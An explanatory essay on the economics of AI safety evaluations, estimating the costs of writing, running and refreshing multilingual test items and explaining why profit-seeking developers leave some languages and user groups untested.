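# The Economics of Keeping AI Safety Evaluations in Step with Deployment

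## What safety evaluations cover and how widely AI is used

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system behaves harmfully or would help someone cause harm. Developers, the companies that train AI models, run these tests before releasing a model and sometimes afterwards, and academic groups and government institutes run them too. People still write and check many of the tests by hand, one language and one subject at a time. AI systems spread much faster, because a model trained on text in dozens of languages can answer in all of them on the day it is released. This difference in pace raises economic questions about what it costs to test one more kind of use, who has reason to pay, and which uses a company can profitably leave untested.

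OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). By early December it had more than 1.2 billion, including over 100 million paying users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Chinese by DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, according to an interview with the head of OpenAI's Indian business reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). The multilingual safety test that *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) uses as its worked example covers ten of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

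Both numbers need qualification. OpenAI's 2025 usage study counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so a person with two accounts could appear twice, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out. And most of the 7,000 languages have few speakers, so a test in ten large languages covers a much larger share of people than of languages. The mismatch remains after both corrections, but its size depends on who uses these systems and for what.

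### From test item to failure rate

Building a test of medical advice for teenagers who write in Swahili, for example, starts with the test items. In one item, a 15-year-old asks whether she can take more of a painkiller that has not helped her headache. Someone has to write that question the way a teenager in Mombasa would type it. Someone with medical training then has to specify what an acceptable answer contains, such as the maximum dose for her age and the interval between doses.

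The tester sends the item to the model, often several times, because the model can answer the same question differently. A grader compares each answer with the reference and marks it as a pass or a fail. An answer that invents a dose fails, and on many tests so does one that refuses to discuss painkillers at all. The grader may be a person or an automated grader, meaning a language model that scores another model's answers. The failure rate is the number of failed answers divided by the number of graded ones. An evaluation is human-built if its items, reference answers or grades come from people. In this example, those people need to know both Swahili and medicine, which partly explains the price.

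Testing a model on more items gives a more precise estimate of its failure rate. If a model fails 5 items out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate on questions of that kind is about 2% to 11%. With 50 failures out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 4% to 6.5%. Even zero failures in 100 items is compatible with a true rate near 3%. If a million people each asked one such question a week, a 3% failure rate would mean 30,000 bad answers a week.

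A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions given to every model, so its scores can be compared between models and over time. It can detect only the failures its writers thought of, and its questions lose their value once they leak into training data or become too easy. Someone then has to replace them, which is called a refresh.

In red-teaming, by contrast, testers search for failures by talking to the model and following up weak answers from different angles. This can turn up kinds of harm that no benchmark covers. But the share of attempts that succeed depends on the testers' skill and patience, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. If a red team finds no failures in Burmese, the model may be safe in Burmese, or the team may have had too few Burmese speakers or too little time to find them.

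### The coverage cell

The Swahili example combines a language, a field of use and a group of users. Each such combination is a coverage cell. A coverage gap is a cell in which people use a system that nobody has adequately tested there.

Testing every combination of *L* languages, *F* fields of use and *G* user groups requires *L × F × G* cells. OpenAI sorts ChatGPT requests into 23 kinds of task. Suppose a tester distinguishes four age groups: children, adolescents, working-age adults and older people. Ten languages then give 920 cells, and each further language adds 92. Fifty languages give 4,600 cells, or 460,000 items at 100 per cell, with new answers to grade for each new model. Dividing tasks more finely raises the total. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) breaks down consumers' work requests into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries, which gives up to about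 16,000 combinations before users are divided by age.

Nobody proposes to test all of these separately. Many cells are close to empty, and if good behaviour in one cell carried over reliably to its neighbours, a few tests could replace many. Much of the disagreement about cost is about how far results carry over.

Translating safety tests is not enough, because what counts as harmful varies by place. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent who seem to have adopted Western values. Someone who builds a test of abusive language by translating English items would have no reason to include it.

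An average can also hide a poor score in one language. In the ten-language test, which Wang and colleagues ran on models from 2022 and 2023, each model received a harmlessness score out of 100 in each language. An early ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6, but its scores ranged from 99.0 in English to 62.6 in Bengali. Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82.2, and its lowest score was 70.1, in Japanese. A buyer in Dhaka who chose between these two models by their averages would have picked the one that scored worse in Bengali. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3 and scored 18.4 in Bengali. Yong and colleagues added the worst-language column themselves, since the usual practice is to report the average. The models are long out of date, but averages can still mislead in this way.

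### How far use has spread

OpenAI publishes usage statistics under the name Signals. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who mainly write in a language other than English made up more than half of active users by June. The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained share fastest since July 2023. The ten-language safety test does not include Portuguese, Uzbek, Kazakh or Burmese.

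Relative growth has been quickest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, health and schooling. Percentage growth looks larger when the starting number is small, but in India the absolute numbers are large too. OpenAI said in February that it had more than 100 million weekly users there, and its India head, Prabhjeet Singh, said in November that the number had doubled since January. If the February figure is close to the January one, India has around 200 million weekly users, perhaps a sixth of the total. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*, also quotes Singh as saying that the company is concentrating on Hindi and regional languages to reach its next users, because most of India does not mainly use English.

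Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period. It takes usage data from its own platforms and adjusts for device shares, internet access and population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share at 16.3% in the second half of 2025 and 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. It reached 18.8% in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). With a working-age population of a little over five billion, that is about a billion people, fewer than the number of users OpenAI claims for one product. Duplicate accounts and users outside the age range could explain part of the difference. So could Microsoft's weak coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China, which Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes.

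OpenAI and Microsoft disagree about whether poorer countries are catching up in AI use. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes a closing gap and cites Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica, which climbed furthest in a ranking by messages per head. Microsoft describes a widening gap, with AI use rising from 22.9% in the first half of 2025 to 28.8% in the second quarter of 2026 in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and from 13.1% to 16.2% in the Global South. Microsoft's claim is better supported, because a country can climb a ranking without the distance between top and bottom shrinking. For testing, the direction of the gap matters less than the growth in both groups. Even at 16.2%, the Global South has more users than the North because far more people live there.

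Microsoft attributes part of the recent surge in AI use in Asia to models that handle local languages better. South Korea's user share rose 43% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and ChatGPT use there jumped after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Japan's share rose 34% over the same period. The evidence is mostly that use rose as the models improved, and Microsoft also credits national policy in Japan and smartphone ownership across the region. If the explanation is even partly right, a developer that improves its model in a language also adds users to that language's coverage cells, and it collects the new revenue whether or not it pays for new safety tests in that language.

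People's requests have also changed. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) reviews the October release of Signals, for which OpenAI automatically classified a million consumer requests a month. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and questions about health and fitness, is now the largest category at 28.1%. Help with programming, maths and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%, though the figures exclude OpenAI's separate coding agent. Images and other media, which text-only tests do not cover, rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. People aged 65 and over tripled their share of requests, to 2.7%.

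The move from editing towards advice probably makes wrong answers riskier, because people can judge a rewrite of their own letter but often can't judge an answer about a symptom. The range of uses also grows without any new users. Six months after signing up, people in OpenAI's sample had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried.

Signals also has incomplete coverage. It includes only adults on personal plans, so it leaves out everyone under 18 and all business accounts. It has no data on users like the Swahili-speaking teenager with the headache, and anyone deciding whether to test her cell would have to guess how many people are in it.

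### How far testing has spread

Published research on AI safety has also grown quickly, mostly in English. Yong and colleagues gathered nearly 300 papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology. They searched abstracts from 2020 to 2024 for "safe" and "safety", discarded the 28% that were about something else, and recorded by hand which languages each remaining paper studied.

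| Year | English only | Other languages, alone or in a mix | Difference | Share of papers beyond English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 23% |

Yong and colleagues stress the difference in the number of papers, which grew from 5 to 83. The shares, calculated here from their counts, show less of a change. Between 2023 and 2024, research beyond English grew about as fast as research in English, though from a much lower base, and the counts before 2023 are too small to show a trend. The field has therefore kept roughly the same imbalance as it has grown, rather than turning away from other languages.

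The counts also overstate the depth of coverage. Chinese, the second most studied language, appears about a tenth as often as English. Most other languages appear only in large multilingual comparisons. Afrikaans, for example, appears in one paper, which also covers about 30 other languages. Yong and colleagues plot just over 40 languages, which do not include Uzbek, Kazakh or Burmese. About half of the English-only papers do not name the language studied.

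A count of papers is an indirect measure of testing. It omits papers whose abstracts mention "toxicity" or "bias" but not "safety", as well as tests that developers run privately, although the published system reports for 24 leading models included multilingual safety work for only 5 of them. Safety research as a whole may well lean further towards English than the count suggests, because Yong and colleagues chose these venues expecting them to be the most linguistically diverse in the field.

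The count ends with 2024, and AI use has grown a lot since then. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Models have also become much more capable outside English. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. Ability tests have been easier to extend to other languages than safety tests. MMMLU, a widely used ability test, has the same knowledge questions in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. A model that scores well on it can answer a Swahili speaker's question, but may still fail to recognise the questions it should handle with care.

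### Four views on closing the gaps

Most people in this debate agree that the gaps exist but disagree about what to do about them. Supporters of testing by risk would direct scarce human effort to the cells where many people use a system or where a mistake does the most damage, and would accept thin testing elsewhere. Supporters of automation expect language models to write, translate and grade tests cheaply enough to cover nearly every cell. Supporters of shared funding argue that governments, foundations and companies should pay for common tests together, because a good test helps every developer but only the one that builds it pays for it. Supporters of legal duties argue that the law should require developers, and the deployers who build services on their models, to test, because they will otherwise leave gaps wherever the harm falls on someone else.

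## What it costs to build, run and renew an evaluation

The strength of each of these views depends partly on the price of testing. If testing a cell cost $50, developers could cover almost every cell, and few people would ask who should pay. At $50,000, most cells will stay untested unless someone decides which ones matter and finds the money.

### Four costs and a formula

A developer pays once to design a test. This work includes deciding what counts as a failure, writing instructions for item writers and graders, and building the software that sends items to the model and stores its answers. Mistakes in the design make its later results unreliable. In the original version of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

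Writing and reviewing items costs money in every cell. Running the test costs money for every new model version, because a model's answers are a poor guide to those of its successor. Refresh costs money for as long as the test stays in use. Together:

*Total = D + (C × n × w) + (V × C × n × r × q) + (T × s × C × n × w′)*

Here *D* is the design cost and *C* is the number of cells, which for a full grid is *L × F × G*. Each cell has *n* items, and each item costs *w* to write and review. The developer tests *V* model versions, runs each item *r* times on each version, and pays *q* to obtain and grade each answer. Each year for *T* years, it replaces a share *s* of the items at a cost of *w′* per new item.

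| Cost | Term | Grows with breadth | Grows with release frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | *D* | No | No |
| Writing and review | *C × n × w* | Yes | No |
| Running | *V × C × n × r × q* | Yes | Yes |
| Refresh | *T × s × C × n × w′* | Yes | Indirectly, if items leak or become too easy sooner |

A developer that doubles both its cells and its releases therefore pays twice as much for writing and four times as much for running.

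The formula leaves out the cost of starting work in a new language. Forty-five people worked on *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for ten African languages. Five of them, including two administrative assistants, worked on the whole project. The other 40 worked in teams of four, one for each language, with three native speakers who labelled the items and a coordinator who recruited them and checked their work. An eleventh language would have needed four more people before any labelling could start.

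### How many items a cell needs

Suppose a model passes all *n* independent items in a cell. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 items, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

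This assumes no failures. With one failure in 300 items, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and a tester needs about 475 items in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule. If no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect, they set the upper limit on its risk at three divided by the number of patients. They can also do this for age and gender subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. A trial with 3,000 adults and 30 teenagers could put the upper limit at 0.1% for the adults but only at about 10% for the teenagers.

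Coverage cells work like these subgroups. A tester could spread 300 items over 15 cells in one language, 20 to a cell. If the model passes them all, its average failure rate across those cells is probably below 1%. But passing all 20 items in one cell only rules out a failure rate above about 14% there. The model could fail one in seven of the questions that Swahili-speaking teenagers ask about their health, and its average would still be under 1% if it never failed in the other cells.

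In a large grid, some cells will show no failures by chance. If a model's true failure rate were exactly 1% in each of 1,600 cells, and each cell had 300 items, the model would still pass every item in about 80 cells.

The rule holds only if the items are independent, so 300 rewordings of the headache question count for far fewer than 300 items. Repeating an item doesn't add one either, though it can expose a failure that a single attempt would miss. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 safety prompts, running each prompt five times and then, separately, 150 times. The share of unsafe answers hardly changed, going from 7.50% to 7.54% for the less safe model and staying at 0.63% for the safer one, so five runs were enough to estimate the overall rate. But they were far too few to identify which prompts could fail.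 Of the prompts with no failures in five tries, 16% failed at least once in 150 for the less safe model, and 3.8% did for the safer one.

Relying on a single run is riskier still. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority result of 20 runs. A single run disagreed with the majority on about 7.5% of prompts, and using three runs reduced the disagreement to 5%. So three runs per prompt is a reasonable minimum for *r*, and more are needed where a rare failure would be serious.

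### A worked example

The prices in this example are assumed. A writer earns $30 for writing an item and its reference answer, and three reviewers earn $5 each for checking it. Each item therefore costs $45, and a cell of 300 items costs $13,500.

| Scope | Cells | Items | Writing and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell | 1 | 300 | $13,500 |
| One language, 5 fields, 3 user groups | 15 | 4,500 | $202,500 |
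| Ten such languages | 150 | 45,000 | $2.025 million |
| 40 languages, 8 fields, 5 user groups | 1,600 | 480,000 | $21.6 million |

From the second-to-last row to the last, the number of languages grows fourfold but the cost grows almost elevenfold, because the developer also distinguishes more fields and groups. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% instead of 1% would multiply every figure by ten.

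For comparison, Hugging Face uses a figure of $50 million to $100 million for training a frontier language model. The widest grid would add 20% to 40% to that cost, which a large developer could afford but a university group could not.

A full grid is the most a tester would have to write at this level of precision, since they can skip near-empty cells and those whose neighbours predict them well. A translator can often adapt an existing item for less than the price of a new one, and a question about rent contracts may serve several age groups unchanged. A tester can also shrink a test set while keeping most of its information. But the $21.6 million covers only the second term of the formula, and it is an upper bound only if an item costs no more than $45.

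### How the assumed prices compare with real pay

$45 looks generous for ordinary native speakers. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) paid 50 native speakers of seven South-East Asian languages $18 an hour to label and translate safety items, and *SEA-Guard* (2026) paid 32 graduate students the same rate to review such items. Both papers describe $18 as more than people usually get for this work. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark with 13 language settings, paid $12 an hour.

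At $18 an hour, $5 pays for nearly 17 minutes of reviewing and $30 pays for an hour and 40 minutes of writing. If a student took 20 minutes to write an item and each reviewer took three minutes to check it, wages would be $8.70 an item. The widest grid would then cost $4.2 million.

Reviews can be cheaper still. *InstructLR* (2025), a method for producing training data in low-resource languages, assumes 40 cents for reviewing and correcting one item. Those items are short, about 75 tokens (word fragments) each, and checking them does not require judging whether an answer could hurt someone. In the worked example, 40-cent reviews would lower the cost of an item only from $45 to $31.20, because most of the money goes to the writer.

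Annotators' hourly wages also don't include the cost of recruiting them. The *SEA-SafeguardBench* team gave every applicant a trial task and paid even those who failed it. Of the 50 annotators it recruited, 15 spoke Thai and only three spoke Filipino. When few speakers of a language apply, a team may have to pay more or wait longer.

Professional translators are a different market, but their pay suggests how quickly the total cost can rise. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) paid annotators the standard commercial translation rate for their region and gave experts double the hourly wage. This provides only a ratio, with no dollar price. If experts wrote and reviewed every item at twice the assumed prices, a cell would cost $27,000.

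Specialists, such as the doctors needed for medical evaluations, could cost even more. Suppose a Swahili-speaking doctor spends 45 minutes writing an item like the headache question and its reference answer, and three other doctors spend ten minutes each checking it. If they all charge $100 an hour (also an assumption), the item costs $125 and the cell $37,500. The price of a cell therefore ranges from about $2,600 to $37,500 depending on who does the work, compared with $13,500 in the example.

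### How many people should judge an item

The example has three reviewers per item. Researchers commonly collect three to five ratings and keep the majority view, which seems adequate for judging whether an answer gives the right dose of painkiller. But native speakers may disagree about whether "banana" is an insult in a given sentence, and a majority vote hides how evenly they split.

*BabelSafe* gives some idea of how often people differ. Ten native speakers judged each sampled item against a written safety rule. Individual judgements matched the dataset's label 81.6% of the time overall, and 72.6% when the item was a model's response. A language model produced the labels, so some mismatches may be its errors.

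In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) asked how best to use a fixed number of ratings. They simulated one model whose answers followed the same pattern as human raters' and a worse one with random noise added. Then they looked for the fewest ratings a statistical test needed to tell the two apart. They fitted the simulation to several real datasets, including 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety.

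The number of ratings needed, and the best way to divide them among raters, depended on the standard used. With 30% noise in the worse model, the chatbot data required 1,000 ratings when the standard was the majority vote, and one rater per conversation worked best. When the standard was the whole spread of opinion, 500 ratings were enough, but they worked best with 80 people rating each of about six conversations. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that reliable results often take more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

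A thousand ratings is a small budget, but it is enough to compare two models. Six conversations are too few to show that failures in a cell are rarer than 1%, however many people rate them. Showing this for a contested subject takes 300 items and a larger panel of raters. Ten reviews per item at $5 each would raise the price of an item in the worked example to $80 and the cost of the widest grid to $38.4 million. It would be cheaper to keep three reviewers for factual items and pay for ten only where people disagree.

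The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treated ratings of different items as unrelated. In practice the same few people rate many items, so one strict or lenient rater can shift the results of an entire test. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this. On a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed for majority-vote accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 when the simulation kept each batch with its own raters.

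Annotators' individual habits matter most for small languages. *AfriGuard* had three annotators per language, so adding items would not have averaged out those habits. Where the three agreed less often, the team told them so and asked them to recheck their labels without saying which were in dispute, and agreement rose as a result. Rechecking catches mistakes, but it may also nudge annotators towards labels they don't agree with.

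Nobody has yet tested the recommended numbers of raters on new data. Pandita and colleagues say their lab could not afford the extra ratings.

### Running the test

The best public accounts of running costs cover agents, systems in which a model works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by agents, across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or about $1.84 an attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) includes data from the same leaderboard, in which 242 complete runs cost about $46,000 and the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks was roughly $800.

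The Hugging Face article, part of the EvalEval Coalition's work, estimates that running everything eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000. Agents need repeated runs more than chatbots do. On τ-bench, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed in all eight. The leaderboard's organisers have paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

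Running costs also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools, so a tester can't estimate them from the model's price alone. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, one agent cost $2,828 to run and got 28.5% of the tasks right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6% right.

These benchmarks measure ability. Most safety tests of chatbots cost far less to run because each item needs only a short answer. If we assume that an answer and its automated grade together cost one cent, a single pass through all 480,000 items in the widest grid costs $4,800. The same number of agent attempts at $1.84 each would cost about $883,000, and running each item eight times would cost $7.1 million for every model version. As companies turn chatbots into agents, running safety tests could come to cost as much as writing them.

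Running costs are already high if people grade the answers. Three graders at $5 each would cost $4,500 per cell and $7.2 million for the widest grid, and the developer would have to pay this again for every version. After three versions, it would have spent as much on grading as on writing the test. Automated graders are attractive largely because they reduce this cost.

Developers also test models during training, so there can be many more versions to test than releases. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published 154 snapshots of each of its 16 Pythia models, or 2,464 in all. Hugging Face cites a finding that testing every snapshot of a model may cost more than its initial training.

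Outside testers can run out of time before they run out of money. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some of them say developers now give them days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and its usage caps stop them from running large tests before release. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the evaluation group METR, attributes the problem to developers granting access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

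In the worked example, putting 480,000 items to a model three times each within five days takes more than three requests a second, day and night. If three people grade one answer to each item, and each spends two minutes on it, the grading takes 48,000 hours. Finishing it in one 40-hour week would take 1,200 graders, or 30 for each of 40 languages, which is ten times as many per language as *AfriGuard* had.

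### Replacing items

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied how long tests stay useful, using 60 text benchmarks, many of them from developers' own reports. It measured whether the scores of the five best models were still far enough apart to separate statistically. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60, meaning that the benchmark could no longer reliably rank the leading models. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five years. The trend with age is weak enough to be chance, but many benchmarks saturate within two years.

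Larger test sets held up better. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to settle the question.

Saturation is less of a problem for a safety test than for an ability test. If every model passes all 300 items in a cell, the test no longer ranks the models, but the 1% bound on each model's failure rate still holds. Akhtar and colleagues make a similar point about tasks that models have truly mastered. Leaked items do more damage, because a model that saw them in training may pass every one and still fail on new questions, and the 3/*n* rule then no longer applies. If leaks force a developer to replace a quarter of its items each year at the original price, the widest grid costs another $5.4 million a year.

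Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the price of replacements will not stay at its original level. They model a benchmark as an asset that loses value as AI improves:

*Score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ B*

*B* is the benchmark's validity. Halving it doubles the noise in the scores, which quadruples the variance from that noise. *B* is a weighted sum over the items, each of which contributes *φ*(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure). The function *φ* peaks when an item is about as hard as the best models can manage, because an item that they all pass or all fail cannot distinguish between them. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much developers or their models have already seen the item or prepared for its format.

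As models improve, the useful items are increasingly the hardest ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that an item's cost rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest items and hiring more ordinary annotators does not help. Replacements therefore become steadily more expensive. Next year's validity equals this year's, minus depreciation, plus what new items add, so a benchmark owner who spends a constant amount cannot keep up with depreciation.

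A private owner who captures only part of a benchmark's social value will invest less in it than society would want. Publishing live items speeds up depreciation, but the owner can become more accountable without exposing them by publishing how it chooses items and experts. The four private benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample don't support the idea that secrecy slows the decline, though so small a group is only weak evidence against it.

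The central assumption is that the cost accelerates. Esposito and Zhang support it with pay data on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. On average, these people earned 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main job. The premium was 35% to 50% for those in the top quarter by task difficulty and scarcity of credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. When tasks were ranked by difficulty alone, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

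These figures support the claim that harder work pays better. They are weaker evidence that costs are accelerating, because they compare easy and hard tasks on one platform and do not track the price of a useful item as models improve. The premium is also modest, since adding 50% to the $30 writing fee gives $45, a smaller increase than replacing a student with a doctor would bring. The paper reports only percentages, not hourly rates, and takes them from a pay study that was still in preparation.

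Esposito and Zhang's paper appears on the website of micro1, which lists Mark Esposito as its chief economist and Liu Zhang as a Harvard researcher. Ali Ansari, one of their co-authors on the pay study, is micro1's founder and chief executive. The company sells expert data and evaluation to AI developers and has annual revenue running above $200 million, according to *Ali Ansari*, a profile on the same site. It would gain if developers and governments came to see expert-written tests as scarce and worth more money. Anyone can check the algebra, but the pay data need confirmation from a source with less at stake.

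Whether replacement tests become more expensive probably depends on what they measure. A question in Swahili about a headache needs to be new, realistic and medically sound, but it doesn't need to be at the limit of a model's ability, so next year's version should cost about as much as this year's. Tests of dangerous abilities are closer to the model in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious software flaws that nobody has published. His company would have to buy information about those flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, 300 items would cost $15 million to $30 million, about as much as the whole 40-language grid.

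## The case for testing where use and risk are greatest

At these prices, developers will leave most cells untested, and supporters of testing by risk argue that they should choose those cells deliberately. Suppose a developer has $405,000, enough to write tests for two languages at $202,500 each. Testing its four candidate languages would prevent harm worth $4 million, $1 million, $500,000 and $50,000 respectively. Testing the top two would prevent $5 million of harm, while testing two at random would prevent about $2.8 million on average. The last language isn't worth testing even for a developer with money to spare, because the test costs about four times as much as the harm it would prevent. The developer would do better to spend that money fixing failures it already knows about.

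A shortage of specialists can limit safety testing more than a shortage of money. A test of whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon needs people who understand the chemistry and are fluent in the language of the test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Export controls can limit who may see the test items, and each additional translator or annotation platform increases the risk that dangerous details could leak. Higher pay won't solve these problems before the next release, so testing low-risk languages leaves these specialists less time for riskier ones.

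### Tiers of coverage

The Forum's brief covers only CBRN risks and advanced cyberattacks, but its method could apply to other harms. The brief proposes three tiers of languages. Developers would build a full testing capability for high-priority languages and a basic one for some others. Low-resource languages would get a safety floor and targeted research.

The Forum would choose languages for the top tier by number of speakers, presence of dangerous actors, diversity of language families and scripts, and availability of resources. Diversity presumably matters because related languages may fail in similar ways, so testing a second one may add little information. In its general advice on coverage, the Forum also lists low-resource status, regional threat activity and the likelihood that attackers will exploit weak safeguards.

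These criteria can conflict. Under the general advice, a shortage of Burmese text and annotators is a reason to test Burmese, but it is also a reason to keep Burmese out of the top tier. The Forum does not specify how to weigh the criteria, how many languages to put in each tier or how many items to use, so two developers could both follow the brief and test quite different languages.

Small samples can detect common failures, which supports testing in tiers. At $45 an item, a 30-item test of one cell costs $1,350, and testing all 15 cells of a language costs $20,250, a tenth of the price of a full test. Thirty items will reveal at least one failure 96% of the time if a cell's true failure rate is 10%, but only 26% of the time if it is 1%. A developer could therefore screen ten languages for the price of one full test and then write more items where it finds failures.

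Screening also partly answers the objection that nobody can rank cells by risk before testing them, but it finds only the failures that its items cover. The Forum describes a red-teaming challenge run by a Singapore government agency, in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got language models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. They found biases about places, ethnic groups and gender that particular communities face. A ranking drawn up in San Francisco would probably have missed some of these, so a developer that tests by risk should keep part of its budget for open-ended searches in places it has ranked low.

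### The developer's rule

A test prevents harm only if the developer fixes what it finds. The harm prevented is

*H = U × p × h × f*

where *U* is the number of answers that users receive, *p* is the failure rate, *h* is the average harm from a failure and *f* is the share of failures that the developer removes because of the test.

Suppose a million people each ask one health question a week in the language that costs $202,500 to test. At a failure rate of 3%, they receive 1.56 million bad answers a year. If the test leads to a fix that removes half of these, and the average bad answer does 64 cents of harm, the test prevents about $500,000 of harm in a year. The average can be this low because most bad answers do no harm, although a few put someone in hospital.

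Society gains from the test if *H* is greater than its cost, *K*. Here the gain is $500,000 minus $202,500, or $297,500. But the developer bears only part of the harm, through lost customers, lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. The rest is external harm, which falls on users or third parties. If the developer bears a share *σ*, it profits from testing only when

*σ × H > K*

If the developer bears 20% of the harm, it gains $100,000 from a test that costs $202,500, so it leaves the gap untested. It would have to bear at least 40.5% of the harm to recover the cost of the test.

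A cell is worth testing but unprofitable to test when *H* is between *K* and *K ÷ σ*. In this example, that includes any language in which a test would prevent between $202,500 and about $1 million of harm. The test is worth its cost to society if the average bad answer does more than 26 cents of harm, but the developer profits only if it does more than $1.30.

All these figures are assumptions, and they leave out some of the developer's costs and revenue. The $202,500 covers only writing and review, and having people grade the answers would add $67,500 for each model version. Good test results may also attract customers such as hospitals and schools, and this revenue could justify a test that prevents little harm. The rule is more useful for predicting which cells developers will neglect than how much they will spend.

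### Where the rule leaves gaps

Writing 4,500 test items costs about the same whether a language has a hundred thousand users or a hundred million, but the harm prevented grows with the number of users. With the figures above, the test is worth its cost to society once about 405,000 people ask a health question each week. It pays for the developer only above about two million, so a profit-seeking developer will skip the languages in between.

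The economist Joel Waldfogel described the general pattern in *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007). When a product has high fixed costs and people want different things, companies serve the groups large enough to cover those costs. A person's options therefore depend on how many others share their tastes. In Waldfogel's research on American radio, black listeners had more stations aimed at them in cities with larger black populations, but they benefited little from a larger white population.

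Unlike a small radio audience, which might get no station at all, people whose language has few speakers still get the AI model, but without the safety test.

The gap is wider in poor countries. Only about one in twelve ChatGPT users pays for the service, and a developer loses little revenue when a free user in a poor country leaves. Measuring *h* in money widens the gap further. If a developer values an injury by the victim's lost earnings, the same injury counts for less in Tanzania than in Norway. A ranking of cells by harm to people should count injuries instead.

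Developers also have little reason to look for harms that nobody traces back to them. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, uses ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. This is an efficient way to find mistakes that customers notice. But a teenager who takes too much of a painkiller for a headache because ChatGPT's answer sounded right has no reason to flag the answer, and she may blame the headache if she feels ill the next day.

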